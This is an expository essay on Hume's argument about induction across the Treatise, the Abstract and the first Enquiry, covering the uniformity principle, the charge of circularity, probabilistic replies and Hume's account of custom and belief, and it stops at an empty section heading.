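# Hume's argument about induction in the Treatise and the first Enquiry

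## Hume's question and his two kinds of truth

The problem of induction concerns inferences from what we have observed to what we have not. Someone who has always found bread nourishing expects the next loaf to nourish too. The Scottish philosopher and historian David Hume (1711–1776) argued that reason gives us no basis for such inferences. He thought we make them out of custom. After we have repeatedly experienced two things together, we come to expect one when we encounter the other, without any reasoning. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right and what he meant by "reason".

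"Induction" is our word for these inferences, not Hume's. He writes of "probable" arguments, and later of "moral reasoning" or reasoning "concerning matter of fact".

### Three versions of the argument

Hume published the argument three times. It first appears in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a short section of Book 1 of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which came out at the end of January 1739. He repeated it in *An Abstract of a Book lately Published*, a pamphlet of March 1740 that summarises the *Treatise* as though someone else had written it. The longest version is Section 4 of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), often called the first *Enquiry* because he later wrote another, on morals.

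The argument in the *Treatise* is a step towards something else, which takes a little of Hume's vocabulary to explain. Hume sorts everything present to the mind by its force. An impression is a vivid perception, such as a sensation or an emotion while we feel it, and an idea is its fainter copy in thought. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, Hume says that when he shuts his eyes and thinks of his room, his ideas match the impressions he had there in everything but liveliness. He holds that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, so nobody can form an idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one. He admits one odd exception, a missing shade of blue that a person might supply from imagination.

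This gave him a method for examining an obscure idea, which was to look for the impression behind it. In this part of the *Treatise* he is troubled by the idea of necessary connexion, the thought that a cause makes its effect happen and does not merely come before it. When he inspects a cause and its effect, he finds only that they are next to each other and that one comes first. So he gives up the direct search and decides to "beat about all the neighbouring fields". One of those fields is the question of why we infer particular effects from particular causes, and he makes his argument about induction while addressing it. The Oxford philosopher Peter Millican (2012) points out in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction* that the argument is inconspicuous, since its core is six fairly short paragraphs inside a detour.

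Within a year or so Hume had changed his mind about the argument's importance. Readers had complained that the *Treatise* was obscure, and in the preface to the *Abstract* he offers them "one simple argument", traced carefully from beginning to end. The argument takes up eight of the pamphlet's 35 paragraphs. In the *Enquiry* it fills nearly all of Section 4, and much of the rest of the book builds on it. Hume later added a notice to the front of the *Enquiry*, disowning the *Treatise* as a "juvenile work" and saying that he had corrected some negligences in its reasoning. That is a good reason to treat the *Enquiry* as the main text, but the other two are still useful because differences between the three versions sometimes show what a step in the argument is for.

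### Relations of ideas and matters of fact

Hume opens Section 4 of the *Enquiry* by dividing everything we can reason about into two kinds. The first kind, relations of ideas, consists of truths we can know by thought alone. His examples are Pythagoras's theorem and that three times five equals half of thirty. Neither depends on what exists. Hume says the truths Euclid demonstrated would be just as certain if nature contained no circles or triangles.

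A matter of fact is a truth that depends on how the world is, and we can conceive its contrary without contradiction. Hume's example is that the sun will rise tomorrow. We are sure that it will, but the proposition that it will not is just as intelligible, and nobody could show it to be false by thought alone.

Relations of ideas are what philosophers call a priori, meaning that we can know them without relying on experience. We still need experience to have the ideas themselves, since on Hume's view all our ideas, including those of bachelors and marriage, ultimately come from it. But once we have these ideas, we can know that bachelors are unmarried without doing a survey.

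Each of the two kinds of truth has its own kind of reasoning. Demonstrative reasoning proceeds with certainty from relations among ideas, so that denying its conclusion is a contradiction. A demonstration is a chain of steps, each of which the mind grasps at once by what Hume calls intuition. Probable reasoning is reasoning to an unobserved matter of fact. The name is a little misleading, because it covers conclusions that nobody seriously doubts, such as that all men must die. Millican suggests that this is why Hume changed the term to "moral" reasoning in the *Enquiry*. The word is used as in "moral certainty", meaning assurance good enough to act on, and has nothing to do with ethics. In a footnote, Hume also reserves "proofs" for arguments from experience that leave no room for doubt, though these are still probable reasoning and not demonstrations.

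The division relies on what commentators call the conceivability principle, the claim that whatever we can clearly conceive is possible. In the *Treatise* Hume calls it an established maxim and gives the example of a golden mountain. We can form the idea of one, so one could exist. He means "possible" in a weak sense, adding the words "at least in a metaphysical sense" in the *Abstract*, and does not claim that the laws of nature allow whatever we can picture. In the *Enquiry* he is more cautious and says only that what we can distinctly conceive implies no contradiction.

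Either wording sets a limit to demonstration. If a demonstration establishes some proposition from ideas alone, then the denial of that proposition is a contradiction. But if we can distinctly conceive the denial, it is not a contradiction, and so there is no such demonstration. Hume needs the principle in this direction only. In the slides for *Hume 2025 Lecture 3* (2025), Millican counts around 30 appeals to it and finds no place where Hume states the converse, that whatever we cannot conceive is impossible. (One remark in the *Treatise*, about a mountain without a valley, comes close.)

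The *Treatise* draws a similar distinction more clumsily. In *Of knowledge*, Hume lists seven relations between things and asks which can change while our ideas of the things stay the same. Resemblance, contrariety, degrees in a quality, and proportions in quantity or number cannot. From the idea of a triangle we discover that its three angles equal two right angles, and this holds as long as the idea stays the same. These four relations give us "knowledge", a word he reserves for certainty. Identity over time, position in space and time, and causation can change even when our ideas of the things do not. If I move one of two objects, for example, the distance between them changes, but my ideas of the objects do not. These three relations fall under "probability".

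The two books divide the two kinds of truth slightly differently. In the *Treatise*, Hume says only algebra and arithmetic are perfectly exact, because he thinks geometry takes its first principles from how things look, and we cannot tell by looking whether two straight lines that meet at a very small angle share a segment. In the first *Enquiry*, published in 1748, he counts geometry as certain too.

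Scholars also disagree about which account has more authority. Many, among them David Owen and Helen Beebee, have taken the theory of relations in the *Treatise* as Hume's considered view and the *Enquiry* as a simplification. Millican (2017), in *Hume's Fork, and his Theory of Relations*, argues that the earlier theory is confused and that Hume was right to drop it. One of his examples is that Venus is larger than Mars. This could not stop being true without a change in one of the planets, so in that sense it depends only on the things compared, yet nobody could learn it by consulting their ideas of Venus and Mars. Hume seems to have confused relations that depend only on the objects with relations we can know from our ideas of them. Millican's case looks strong on at least one point, since in all three versions of the argument Hume relies on what we can conceive, and never on the list of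 seven relations, to rule out demonstrations about the course of nature.

### Applied mathematics and Kant's objection

Applied mathematics seems hard to place under either of Hume's two kinds of truth, since engineers calculate what bodies will do. Hume calls it "mixed mathematics", and his example is the law of motion that the force of a moving body varies with its "solid contents" multiplied by its velocity. In modern terms, momentum is mass times velocity, *p* = *mv*. A body of 1 kilogram moving at 20 metres per second therefore has as much momentum as one of 20 kilograms moving at 1 metre per second. Hume concludes that a small force can shift a great obstacle if some machine makes it move fast enough.

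The multiplication is a relation of ideas, but the law is a matter of fact. We can conceive of the force of bodies varying in some other way, and we know only from experience that it does not. Mathematics helps us discover such laws and work out what follows from them in a particular case, but Hume insists that "all the abstract reasonings in the world" could not have led us to the law itself.

So the division survives, but as a division of truths, not of whole calculations. An engineer's calculation can be demonstrative in every step and still end in a matter of fact, because one of its premises was a matter of fact. Denying the result is a contradiction only if one also accepts the premises. Millican distinguishes a demonstrative argument from a demonstration of its conclusion. "All birds are swans, all swans are white, therefore all birds are white" is a good demonstrative argument, but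 it does not demonstrate that all birds are white.

Immanuel Kant raised a more serious objection. He called a judgment analytic when its predicate is already part of the concept of its subject, and synthetic when the predicate adds something. He held that some judgments are both synthetic and a priori, so that we can know something substantial without learning it from experience. Mathematics was his main example. He thought that the concepts of seven, five and addition do not already contain twelve. In the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), he complains that Hume "heedlessly severed" pure mathematics from the rest of a priori knowledge. Kant knew that Hume regarded mathematics as a priori, but objected that Hume took it to rest on the principle of contradiction alone and so never saw that it raised the same puzzle as metaphysics.

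The objection does Hume limited harm on arithmetic. He says that thought alone can discover a relation of ideas and that its denial is a contradiction, without requiring that its subject contain its predicate. Later definitions of "analytic" are also wider than Kant's. The logician Gottlob Frege counted any truth that can be proved from definitions and logic, and the truth that seven plus five is twelve may well be analytic in that sense. Geometry is harder, because Kant thought that Euclid's theorems were both a priori and true of the space we live in. Physicists have since concluded that physical space is not exactly Euclidean, which favours Hume's distinction between what follows from Euclid's ideas and what exists in nature.

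Kant's example that bears on induction is the principle that every change has a cause. He thought we know this a priori and that it is true of the world. Hume had already argued against that in the *Treatise*. He says the idea of a cause is distinct from the idea of a beginning, so we can conceive of something not existing at one moment and existing at the next without adding any cause. It follows from the conceivability principle that nobody can demonstrate that whatever begins to exist has a cause. Hume supposed that we get the belief from observation and experience, but Millican remarks in his *Overview of Treatise Book 1 Part 3, Sections 1-10* that Hume never goes back to explain how.

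The *Prolegomena* contains little that would force a reader who sides with Hume to change their mind. Tolley (2021) describes its method as starting from something "already known to be dependable" and tracing it to its source. That is fair for mathematics, which Hume grants, but for causation it assumes what he questions. Even if Kant were right, we would know that whatever happens to a man who steps into deep water has some cause, but not that water drowns people. Hume separates the question of whether every event has a cause from the question of how we know what effects particular causes have, and his argument about induction starts from the second.

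### Why we need experience to know causes

Hume first argues that all reasoning about matters of fact we neither perceive nor remember rests on the relation of cause and effect. A man asked why he believes that his friend is in France will mention another fact, such as a letter from the friend or a plan the friend had announced. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there, and someone who hears a voice in the dark concludes that a person is present. In each case, we infer one fact from another because we take one to have caused the other.

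Hume does not require the causal link to be direct. Heat and light are both effects of fire, so we can infer either from the other. This also explains apparent counterexamples. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, but it is a sign of one because a drop in air pressure causes both.

Hume supports the step mainly with examples, and in the *Enquiry* he says only that such reasonings "seem" to rest on cause and effect. In the *Treatise* he also argues by elimination. Of the three relations that can vary while our ideas stay the same, only causation lets us infer things we do not perceive. Even our belief that the hat now on the peg is the one we left there depends on supposing that nothing has happened to replace it, which is already a judgment about causes. Millican notes that stating the step first, as Hume does in the *Abstract* and the *Enquiry*, has an advantage, because Hume's later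 conclusions about causal reasoning then apply to all reasoning about unobserved fact.

Hume next argues that we cannot know causes and effects a priori. He imagines Adam, newly created, with perfect powers of reason and no experience. However closely Adam looked at clear, flowing water, he could not have worked out that he would drown in it, and the glow and heat of a fire would not have told him that it could burn him to death. People readily accept this when the effect is strange. Nobody would guess that two smooth slabs of marble, laid together, strongly resist being pulled straight apart but slide sideways easily. Nobody could have worked out in advance that gunpowder explodes, or why bread feeds a man and not a tiger.

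Hume argues that we can predict effects only from experience, but we resist this idea when the effects are familiar. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, it seems obvious that the second will move, and we imagine that we could have predicted this on our first day in the world. Hume attributes this impression to custom, which is hardest to notice where it is strongest. The second ball's motion is a separate event from the first's, and nothing we can see in the first contains it. Both balls might stop dead, or the first might bounce straight back or fly off to one side, and we can conceive of each outcome as easily as the one we expect.

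Some causal truths, such as that a fatal dose kills, can be known a priori because they describe the cause by its effect. But we still need experience to tell whether the powder in this glass is a fatal dose. Hume makes the same reply to people who argue that every effect must have a cause because that is what "effect" means. Every husband has a wife, he says, but it does not follow that every man is married.

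Looking for deeper causes doesn't help either. A chemist can explain why bread nourishes, but the explanation appeals to further causes that people also had to learn about from experience. Hume thinks that enquiry can reduce many particular effects to a few general causes, such as gravity and the communication of motion by impulse, but gives us no insight into why those hold.

In the *Treatise*, Hume argues very briefly that we cannot infer the existence of one object from the bare idea of another. Such an inference would make it impossible to conceive anything different, but we can conceive something different because distinct ideas are separable. In the *Enquiry* he also objects that, without experience, the mind would have to invent an effect, and that the invention would be "entirely arbitrary".

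Our ability to conceive of other outcomes shows only that reason cannot prove, from the look of the first ball, that the second will move. Reason might still find this outcome more likely than the rest. Even if the balls could do a hundred different things, there could be some a priori ground for betting heavily on one of them. Hume's added claim that the choice is arbitrary rules this out. If nothing favours any outcome over its rivals before experience, reason cannot supply even a good guess. Millican stresses this feature of the text, and it makes the *Enquiry* version stronger than the other two. However, conceivability gives Hume something close to a proof, while for arbitrariness he has to rely on our finding, when we look, that the first ball offers no hint of what the second will do. Someone who thinks that simpler outcomes are more probable in advance of all experience would be slower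 to accept that claim.

If Hume is right, Adam has to see balls collide before he can predict what will happen. After enough collisions, he will expect the second ball to move as soon as he sees the first approach. But he has seen only past collisions, not the one he is predicting. By this point in the *Enquiry*, Hume has traced our reasoning about matters of fact to cause and effect, and our knowledge of cause and effect to experience. He then asks a further question, which he thinks may be harder: "What is the foundation of all conclusions from experience?"

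## The uniformity principle and the charge of circularity

Hume says that even after we have experience of causes and effects, our conclusions from it are "not founded on reasoning, or any process of the understanding". In his example, someone about to eat a slice of bread concludes that it will nourish them because bread has always done so and this slice looks and feels the same. Hume grants that this conclusion "may justly be inferred" and asks only what reasoning leads to it.

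### The argument in eight steps

Hume never numbered the steps of his argument, but Millican finds eight main stages across the three versions. They apply to the bread example roughly as follows.

1. That this bread will nourish me is something I have not observed. All inferences to unobserved matters of fact rest on cause and effect.
2. We cannot know causes and effects a priori. Nothing in the look or feel of bread reveals that it nourishes.
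3. So the inference rests on experience, in this case the constant conjunction of eating bread and feeling nourished.
4. Every inference from experience takes for granted that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
5. If reason supports that assumption, it does so through the senses, intuition, demonstrative reasoning or probable reasoning.
6. None of these can support it.
7. So the assumption has no foundation in reason.
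8. So the inference about the bread has no foundation in reason either.

Commentators call the assumption in step 4 the uniformity principle. The inference needs it because past experience, even if we treat it as infallible, covers only the loaves I have eaten and the times when I ate them. The new loaf may be "only in appearance similar". Hume insists that the proposition that such objects have always had such an effect is far from being the same as the proposition that similar-looking objects will have similar effects. Anyone who infers the second from the first has assumed that the loaves already eaten are a guide to the new one.

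### How much the principle covers

In the *Treatise*, Hume introduces the principle with a condition. "If reason determin'd us", he writes, it would proceed on the principle that instances we have not experienced must resemble those we have, and that the course of nature stays the same. Taken alone, this is a claim about what reason would need, so a person who expected food to nourish them merely out of habit might be assuming nothing. Three paragraphs later, Hume drops the condition and says that probability "is founded on the presumption of a resemblance" between observed and unobserved. In the *Enquiry*, he never includes the condition and says that all our conclusions from experience "proceed upon the supposition" that the future will conform to the past.

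The unqualified statement gives Hume a stronger argument, since any weakness in the principle now affects every inference from experience and not just those that reason produces. But it also seems to misdescribe how people think. Hardly anyone reflects on the course of nature before eating bread, as Hume himself says later in the *Treatise*. Millican reconciles the statement with this observation by treating the principle as something we show in our behaviour. Someone who counts past loaves as evidence about the next one thereby supposes that the past bears on the future, even if they never think about it.

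A harder objection to step 4 is that no version of the principle seems both true and useful. If it means that unobserved things resemble observed ones in every respect, it is plainly false. I ate all my previous loaves before today, but it does not follow that I will eat the next one before today. Hume knew that resemblance can mislead. He remarks that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. But if the principle means only that the future resembles the past in some respects, we cannot use it to predict anything about bread. If we add "in the relevant respects", we need to know which respects those are.

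The objection is damaging if Hume meant the principle as a missing premise that would make the inference from "bread has always nourished me" deductively valid. Antony Flew and David Stove both read him this way. Millican, in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, argues that they were wrong. The principle as Hume words it in the *Enquiry* is far too vague to serve as such a premise, and he thought that inferences from experience could go wrong even in a uniform world, because we may have overlooked some cause. On Millican's reading, the principle is that past cases count as positive evidence about future ones. This is not obviously false, and it is not empty, because a gambler who has lost every game and concludes that a win is due treats the past as evidence pointing the other way.

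This reply doesn't specify which resemblances matter, and Hume offers no rule for identifying them in advance, but his argument doesn't need one. If someone proposes a more exact principle, such as that loaves with the same colour and texture nourish alike, it still states a matter of fact about loaves nobody has eaten yet. Hume can therefore ask what supports it, just as he does with the vaguer principle.

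### The senses, intuition and demonstration

In the *Treatise* and the *Abstract*, Hume goes straight from the uniformity principle to the two kinds of reasoning that might establish it. In the *Enquiry*, he first rules out perception and intuition as supports. Our senses inform us of the colour, weight and consistence of bread, but not of the qualities that fit it to nourish a human body, so we do not perceive that a new loaf has the power that past loaves had. We also do not grasp the step from past loaves to the new one by intuition.

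These additions make step 5 look much less like a guess. Millican points out that Hume had listed the kinds of evidence philosophers commonly recognised in his *Letter from a Gentleman* (1745): intuitive, demonstrative, sensible and moral. Hume eliminates the same four in the *Enquiry*. Memory is missing from the list, but he already takes it for granted when he allows that we know what past loaves did.

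Hume says that if the connection between the two propositions is not immediate, some "medium", or intermediate step, must join them. The term comes from John Locke's account of reasoning, in which every argument is a chain of intermediate ideas linking premise to conclusion. These chains can be demonstrative or probable, so Hume has two kinds to consider.

He dismisses demonstration quickly. We can distinctly conceive of something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, but tastes of salt or burns like fire. We can also conceive of trees that flourish in December and January and decay in May and June. Since none of this implies a contradiction, nobody can prove it false by demonstration. Adding what we have observed to the premises makes no difference, because it is consistent to say that bread nourished everyone until yesterday and will poison them tomorrow.

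This argument relies on the conceivability principle, that whatever we can conceive is possible, and critics have doubted it. For about two thousand years people tried to construct, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle. They presumably thought they could conceive of succeeding, but in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that no such construction exists. The philosopher Saul Kripke later gave a different kind of example. If water is H₂O by its nature, then water made of something else is impossible, however easily we seem to imagine it. Perhaps, in the same way, anything with the chemistry of bread must nourish us.

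Kripke's kind of case does little to weaken Hume's argument. We needed experiments to find out what water is made of, and a necessity that we can discover only by experiment does not provide a demonstration from ideas. The *Enquiry*'s wording is safer here because it mentions only contradiction. Squaring the circle is a harder case for Hume, because the contradiction was real and people missed it. Hume can reply that they never conceived of the construction distinctly, since none of them could describe one that worked, whereas we can describe burning snow in as much detail as anyone likes. This reply does not prove that the description of burning snow hides no contradiction, but it leaves the critic to find one.

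### Probability before experience

A more promising way round Hume's argument is to give up on certainty. Our ability to conceive of a change in nature shows that uniformity is not certain a priori, but it might still be probable a priori. Hume rejects demonstration because it would have to deliver certainty, and he rejects probable reasoning because it depends on experience. An argument that delivered only probability, without relying on experience, would escape both objections. Stove pointed out, against Karl Popper, that Hume had not ruled out this kind of argument, and Millican agrees that this is a real gap. Hume never considers such arguments, though he concedes near the end of Section 4 that readers may suspect "the enumeration is not compleat".

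Whether anyone can exploit the gap is another matter. Suppose that each loaf either nourishes or does not, and that ten out of ten have nourished. One way of being impartial before any experience is to give every possible sequence of results the same probability. Ten successes followed by another success is then exactly as probable as ten successes followed by a failure, so the chance that the eleventh loaf will nourish is 1/2. It would have been 1/2 after a thousand successes too. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was impartial in a different way. He treated every proportion of successes, from none to all, as equally probable at the start. After *n* successes in *n* trials, the probability of another is then

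(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

which comes to 11/12 after ten loaves.

Both assignments look fair, but only Laplace's allows us to learn from experience, because it gives uniform sequences a higher probability than mixed ones before any observations are made. Anyone who prefers it because it allows learning has therefore assumed some uniformity. The first assignment fits better with Hume's claim that, before experience, one outcome is as arbitrary as another, but under that assignment past outcomes give no information about future ones.

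Donald Williams, in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), tried to avoid choosing a starting point. Whatever the true proportion of nourishing loaves in a large population, more than nine in ten of the possible samples of a thousand loaves match it to within three percentage points. We can show this by arithmetic, without relying on experience. Williams argued that a large sample therefore probably resembles the whole, and Stove later defended a similar argument. The arithmetic is correct, but Williams also had to assume that we were as likely to draw any one sample as any other. We were not, because all our loaves come from the past. If bread stopped nourishing people tomorrow, a sample of past loaves would be a very poor match for the whole. To rule that out, we need some reason to think that the date makes no difference to whether a loaf nourishes, which is very close to the uniformity principle.

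### The two charges of circularity

That leaves ordinary probable reasoning. Bread has kept nourishing people, and nature in general has been steady for as long as anyone remembers, so it seems natural to conclude that nature will stay that way. Hume objects in all three versions that this reasoning is circular, but he doesn't always mean quite the same thing by that.

In the *Treatise*, Hume's objection is about causes. Probable reasoning arises from the presumption that unobserved things resemble observed ones, so the presumption cannot arise from probable reasoning. Hume writes that "the same principle cannot be both the cause and effect of another", and adds, apparently as a joke, that this may be the only certain truth about causation. His objection in the *Enquiry* is about proof, since he says that supporting the presumption with an argument from experience is "taking that for granted,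 which is the very point in question".

The version in the *Enquiry* is better because it concerns how the belief in uniformity could be proved, not what causes it. A person's early inferences might strengthen a general belief in uniformity, which then helps to produce later inferences. This isn't circular, because the inferences that strengthen the belief are not the ones it later helps to produce. So the causal objection in the *Treatise* shows only that the belief cannot have first come from probable reasoning. The objection about proof applies however the belief came about, because past inferences, no matter how many succeeded, support the next one only if the past is a guide to the future.

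Some twentieth-century defenders of induction, among them Max Black, denied that this is a vicious circle. They argued from the premise that inductive inferences have mostly succeeded to the conclusion that the next one will probably succeed. This argument uses an inductive rule but does not have the uniformity principle as a premise, and they held that using a rule is different from assuming that it works.

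The distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer Hume. Millican separates an argument whose conclusion is also one of its premises from one that depends for its authority on what it is meant to establish, and Hume's charge is of the second kind. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon showed the problem with accepting arguments of that kind. People who followed the opposite rule to ours would always expect that what has usually happened will not happen next. Their predictions would mostly have failed, so by their own rule they should expect the next one to succeed. They could therefore defend their rule exactly as we defend ours, and an argument of this form cannot give us a reason to choose between the two.

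One possible reply is that induction is reliable and the opposite rule is not, and that a reliable rule can give us knowledge whether or not we can defend it. James Van Cleve argued along these lines in 1984. If he is right, an inductive defence of induction may be perfectly good for people who live in a uniform world. But people who follow the opposite rule could say the same of a world that suited them, and we would have to predict something to find out which world we live in.

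### Hidden powers

People who hear this argument often reply that bread nourishes because of something in it. Hume considers this reply in the *Treatise*. According to the reply, bread has always produced nourishment, and it could not have done so without a power to produce it. Since a power necessarily brings its effect with it, we may infer the power from the past effects and the new effect from the power.

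Hume says he could attack the very idea of such a power but would rather not rest one part of his system on another, so he grants for the moment that the bread had one. Past experience shows at most that those particular loaves had it when I ate them. I can perceive only the new loaf's colour, texture and other sensible qualities, which are not the power, so Hume asks why I should suppose that the power is there too. If the answer is that in our experience like powers have always gone with like qualities, he asks why we should extend that experience to a new case. Any answer of the same sort raises the same question, without end.

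In the *Enquiry*, Hume again presents the problem as a circle rather than a regress. He argues that the step from "such qualities have always gone with such powers" to "they always will" is neither intuitive nor demonstrative, and that basing it on experience begs the question. He adds that the secret nature of things may change "without any change in their sensible qualities". This sometimes happens, as when food that looks fine turns out to be bad, and Hume asks what argument assures us that it will not always happen.

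The passage is important, even though it comes at the end of the argument. As Millican notes, it shows that the argument does not depend on Hume's own theory of causation, which many philosophers reject. Galen Strawson, for example, has argued that nature's regularity would be an outrageous coincidence without real powers. Hume could accept this without weakening his argument, because a power that bread has had only until now explains past regularity just as well as a power that it will keep forever.

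### Price and Shepherd on the necessity of causes

Other critics start from the principle that every change has a cause. Richard Price, a Welsh minister and philosopher who knew Hume, took this as self-evident, since he found nothing more absurd than "a change without a changer". He uses the principle to defend induction in a footnote to his *Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758), which Millican quotes. Price argues that when events keep turning out the same way, their constancy must have a cause, and that we see intuitively that it lies in "causes regularly and constantly operating". He adds that our expectation that a run will continue grows stronger as the run gets longer. Hume published seven more editions of the *Enquiry* after Price's footnote appeared, and Millican thinks Hume must have known of it.

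Hume had already denied in the *Treatise* that the causal principle is self-evident. But even if we grant it to Price, it doesn't show that bread will nourish us tomorrow. It implies that something has been operating constantly so far, and that if bread stopped nourishing people, that change would have a cause too. It doesn't imply that no such cause will arise, because the principle allows any number of changes as long as each has a cause.

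The Scottish philosopher Mary Shepherd made a more careful attempt in *An Essay upon the Relation of Cause and Effect* (1824). She argued that if two things were exactly alike, in exactly the same circumstances, and had different effects, the difference would have come from nothing. She thought this impossible, and concluded that like causes must have like effects. Her argument still attracts attention. "Shepherd Contra Hume on Ordinary Induction", by Robert Ziegler and Travis Tanner, won the Hume Society's essay prize for 2025.

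If Shepherd is right, nature cannot change its ways, and the only question left about the loaf is whether it is like the others. That would be a considerable gain, but the remaining question is close to the one Hume was asking about things "only in appearance similar". Shepherd answers that we can go by how a thing was made as well as by how it looks. If a baker made the loaf from the same ingredients in the same way, it must have the same nature. Her principle guarantees this if the ingredients and the baking were exactly alike, but we judge that the flour is the same from its look and feel, or from where it came from, so we can doubt the flour as we doubted the bread. Her principle also rests on the claim that nothing can begin without a cause, which Hume had denied that anyone can demonstrate.

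### From the principle to the inference

If none of these supports holds, the uniformity principle has no foundation in reason, but Millican points out that step 8 does not immediately follow. Hume thinks that inferences about matters of fact rest on both the principle and experience, even though the principle itself does not rest on experience. Those inferences might similarly rest on both the principle and reason, even if the principle itself does not rest on reason.

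Millican answers that, for Hume, an inference is "founded on" whatever gives it its authority. My memories of past loaves are no evidence about this one unless the past is a guide to the future, so whatever authority the inference has must come through the uniformity principle. If the principle gets no authority from reason, neither does the inference. On this reading step 8 is valid, but the conclusion is then about authority and not only about how the mind works, which other scholars dispute.

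In Section 5 of the *Enquiry*, Hume says more plainly that in all reasonings from experience "there is a step taken by the mind" that no argument supports. We still take that step, for example whenever we eat, so he concludes that something other than argument must lead us to it.

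## Custom as the source of inference, and how far to trust it

Hume argues in *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts* that custom produces our inferences from experience. He uses the word for any tendency to repeat an act that comes from having repeated it before and not from reasoning. He admits that naming the tendency doesn't explain it, and that we may never learn why repetition affects us in this way, but everyone already recognises habit in other parts of life.

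### One instance and a hundred

Hume's main evidence is the number of instances we need before we draw an inference. With things like eggs, whose likeness can mislead us, we come to rely on a particular result only after a long run of uniform trials. He asks how reasoning could draw a conclusion from a hundred instances that it could not draw from one, if all the instances are alike. In geometry, someone who proves a theorem about one circle has proved it for all circles and learns nothing by inspecting more, whereas habits grow stronger with repetition.

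Hume's conclusion that reason is "incapable of any such variation" is too strong. A hundred successes are harder to attribute to chance than one. By Laplace's formula, the probability of another success is 2/3 after one success and 101/102 after a hundred. Hume could answer that Laplace had already assumed some uniformity. Still, the contrast between one instance and a hundred shows only that we don't infer as geometers do. A mind that calculated by Laplace's formula would also grow more confident with repetition, and Hume needs the negative argument as well to show that such a mind wouldn't be using reason alone.

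### From conjunction to belief

The *Treatise* describes the process in more detail. When someone repeatedly sees flames and feels heat beside them, the two ideas become associated, so that thinking of a flame leads the person to think of heat, much as hearing a familiar word makes us think of its meaning. When the person then sees a new flame, the sight is an impression, with a force that mere ideas lack. Some of that force passes along the association to the idea of heat, making it so lively that the person believes there is heat nearby. Hume therefore defines a belief as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression".

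Hume tests whether belief requires a present impression by taking the impression away. If I only think of a flame, my mind still moves to the idea of heat, but I don't believe that anything is hot.

Hume gives two reasons for thinking that belief consists in the liveliness of an idea. First, we can combine ideas as we please, so if believing meant adding another idea, we could believe whatever we liked. But we can picture a man's head on a horse's body and still cannot make ourselves believe in such an animal. Second, he imagines two people reading the same book, one as a romance and the other as a true history. They form the same ideas in the same order, so the difference in belief must lie in how those ideas feel.

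Hume points out that a picture of an absent friend makes our idea of the friend more vivid, to show that liveliness can pass from one perception to another. This example gives only partial support. As Hume notes, the picture has this effect because we already believe that the friend exists, so the example shows an impression strengthening an idea, but not turning something we merely imagine into something we believe.

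Liveliness is also a poor measure of belief, since a good novel can be far more vivid than a dull history. Hume came to see this difficulty, and in an appendix he published in 1740 he allows that a poem may present its object in brighter colours than a historical narrative does, but insists that the poem still feels different from something we believe. He tries "solidity", "firmness" and "steadiness" as names for the difference and confesses that he cannot explain it perfectly. He is left mostly with an account of what beliefs do, such as weighing more in our thoughts and guiding our actions. This weakens his theory of what belief is, but belief could still come from custom.

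The process need not involve remembering past cases. A traveller who comes to a deep river stops at once, without recalling anyone who drowned. Hume thinks this removes any excuse for saying that the traveller first reasoned their way to the uniformity principle.

### Ships at sea, and a hundred against fifty

Past experience is often mixed. In *Of the probability of causes*, Hume supposes that nineteen of every twenty ships that go to sea return. If I watch twenty ships leave, I picture nineteen returning and one sinking. But when only one ship leaves, I cannot picture it partly returning. Custom still inclines me to expect what happened before, but its force is divided equally among twenty images, nineteen of a safe return and one of a wreck. The nineteen agree, so they merge into one strong image. The image of a wreck opposes it, so I expect the return only with the force left over "after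 substracting the inferior".

Hume does not do the sum, but his description implies one. With *a* cases on the stronger side and *b* on the weaker, the force of the belief is

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*),

which comes to 18/20, or 0.9, for the ship. This is lower than the probability of its return, 0.95, because it measures how far one expectation outweighs the other. Ten returns and ten wrecks would give zero, and experience as evenly divided as that does leave us with no expectation either way.

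In another example, from the first *Enquiry*, a hundred instances on one side and fifty on the other produce only a doubtful expectation, whereas a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. The formula gives 1/3 for the first case and about 0.98 for the second. But here Hume tells us to subtract the smaller number from the larger to find the exact force of the evidence. Taken literally, that would make 1,050 cases against 1,000 as strong as 50 against none. He can hardly have meant this, since he thinks uniform experience gives much more assurance than a nearly even record. The *Treatise* avoids the problem because there the cases divide a fixed amount of force between them.

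Large numbers are a problem for both versions. We prefer a side with 10,001 chances to one with 10,000, but nobody could feel so small a difference in the liveliness of two images. Hume raises this problem himself and answers that we learn from small numbers that more chances deserve more confidence, then apply this as a rule to large ones. If so, we form at least some judgements of probability by counting rather than by how strongly an image strikes us.

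### Learning from a single experiment

We can also discover a cause from one careful experiment, even though one experiment cannot create a habit. Hume answers that we may have seen this particular effect only once, but we have seen millions of cases of the general principle that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects. The habit attaches to that principle, and we apply it to the new case. Here, he says, reflection produces custom "in an oblique and artificial manner".

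Chamberlain (2025) illustrates this in *Hume's "General Rules"* with a houseplant that has strange holes in one leaf. The owner rules out the stem and the other leaves, which are familiar and have never made holes in anything. If the only other unfamiliar thing there is an insect, the owner will blame the insect after seeing it once.

Hume has now, in a sense, brought the uniformity principle back as a premise, but he thinks that our confidence in it came from custom, so he has not given it a foundation in reason. His answer implies, however, that adults hardly ever have to build up confidence from one instance to a hundred. Hume says that nobody who has reached maturity can still be acquainted with that gradual process. His contrast between one instance and many therefore fits beginners best, or things like eggs, whose looks we have learnt not to trust.

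Even beginners can sometimes learn from a single experience. In the *Enquiry*, Hume describes a child who keeps away from candles after being hurt by touching a flame. One burn seems to be enough. In the 1950s the American psychologist John Garcia found that rats avoid a flavour if they fall ill after tasting it once. Hume was probably wrong to think that associations always form gradually. But these cases do not count against his main claim, because neither the child nor the rat has an argument for expecting the same result.

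### What animals add

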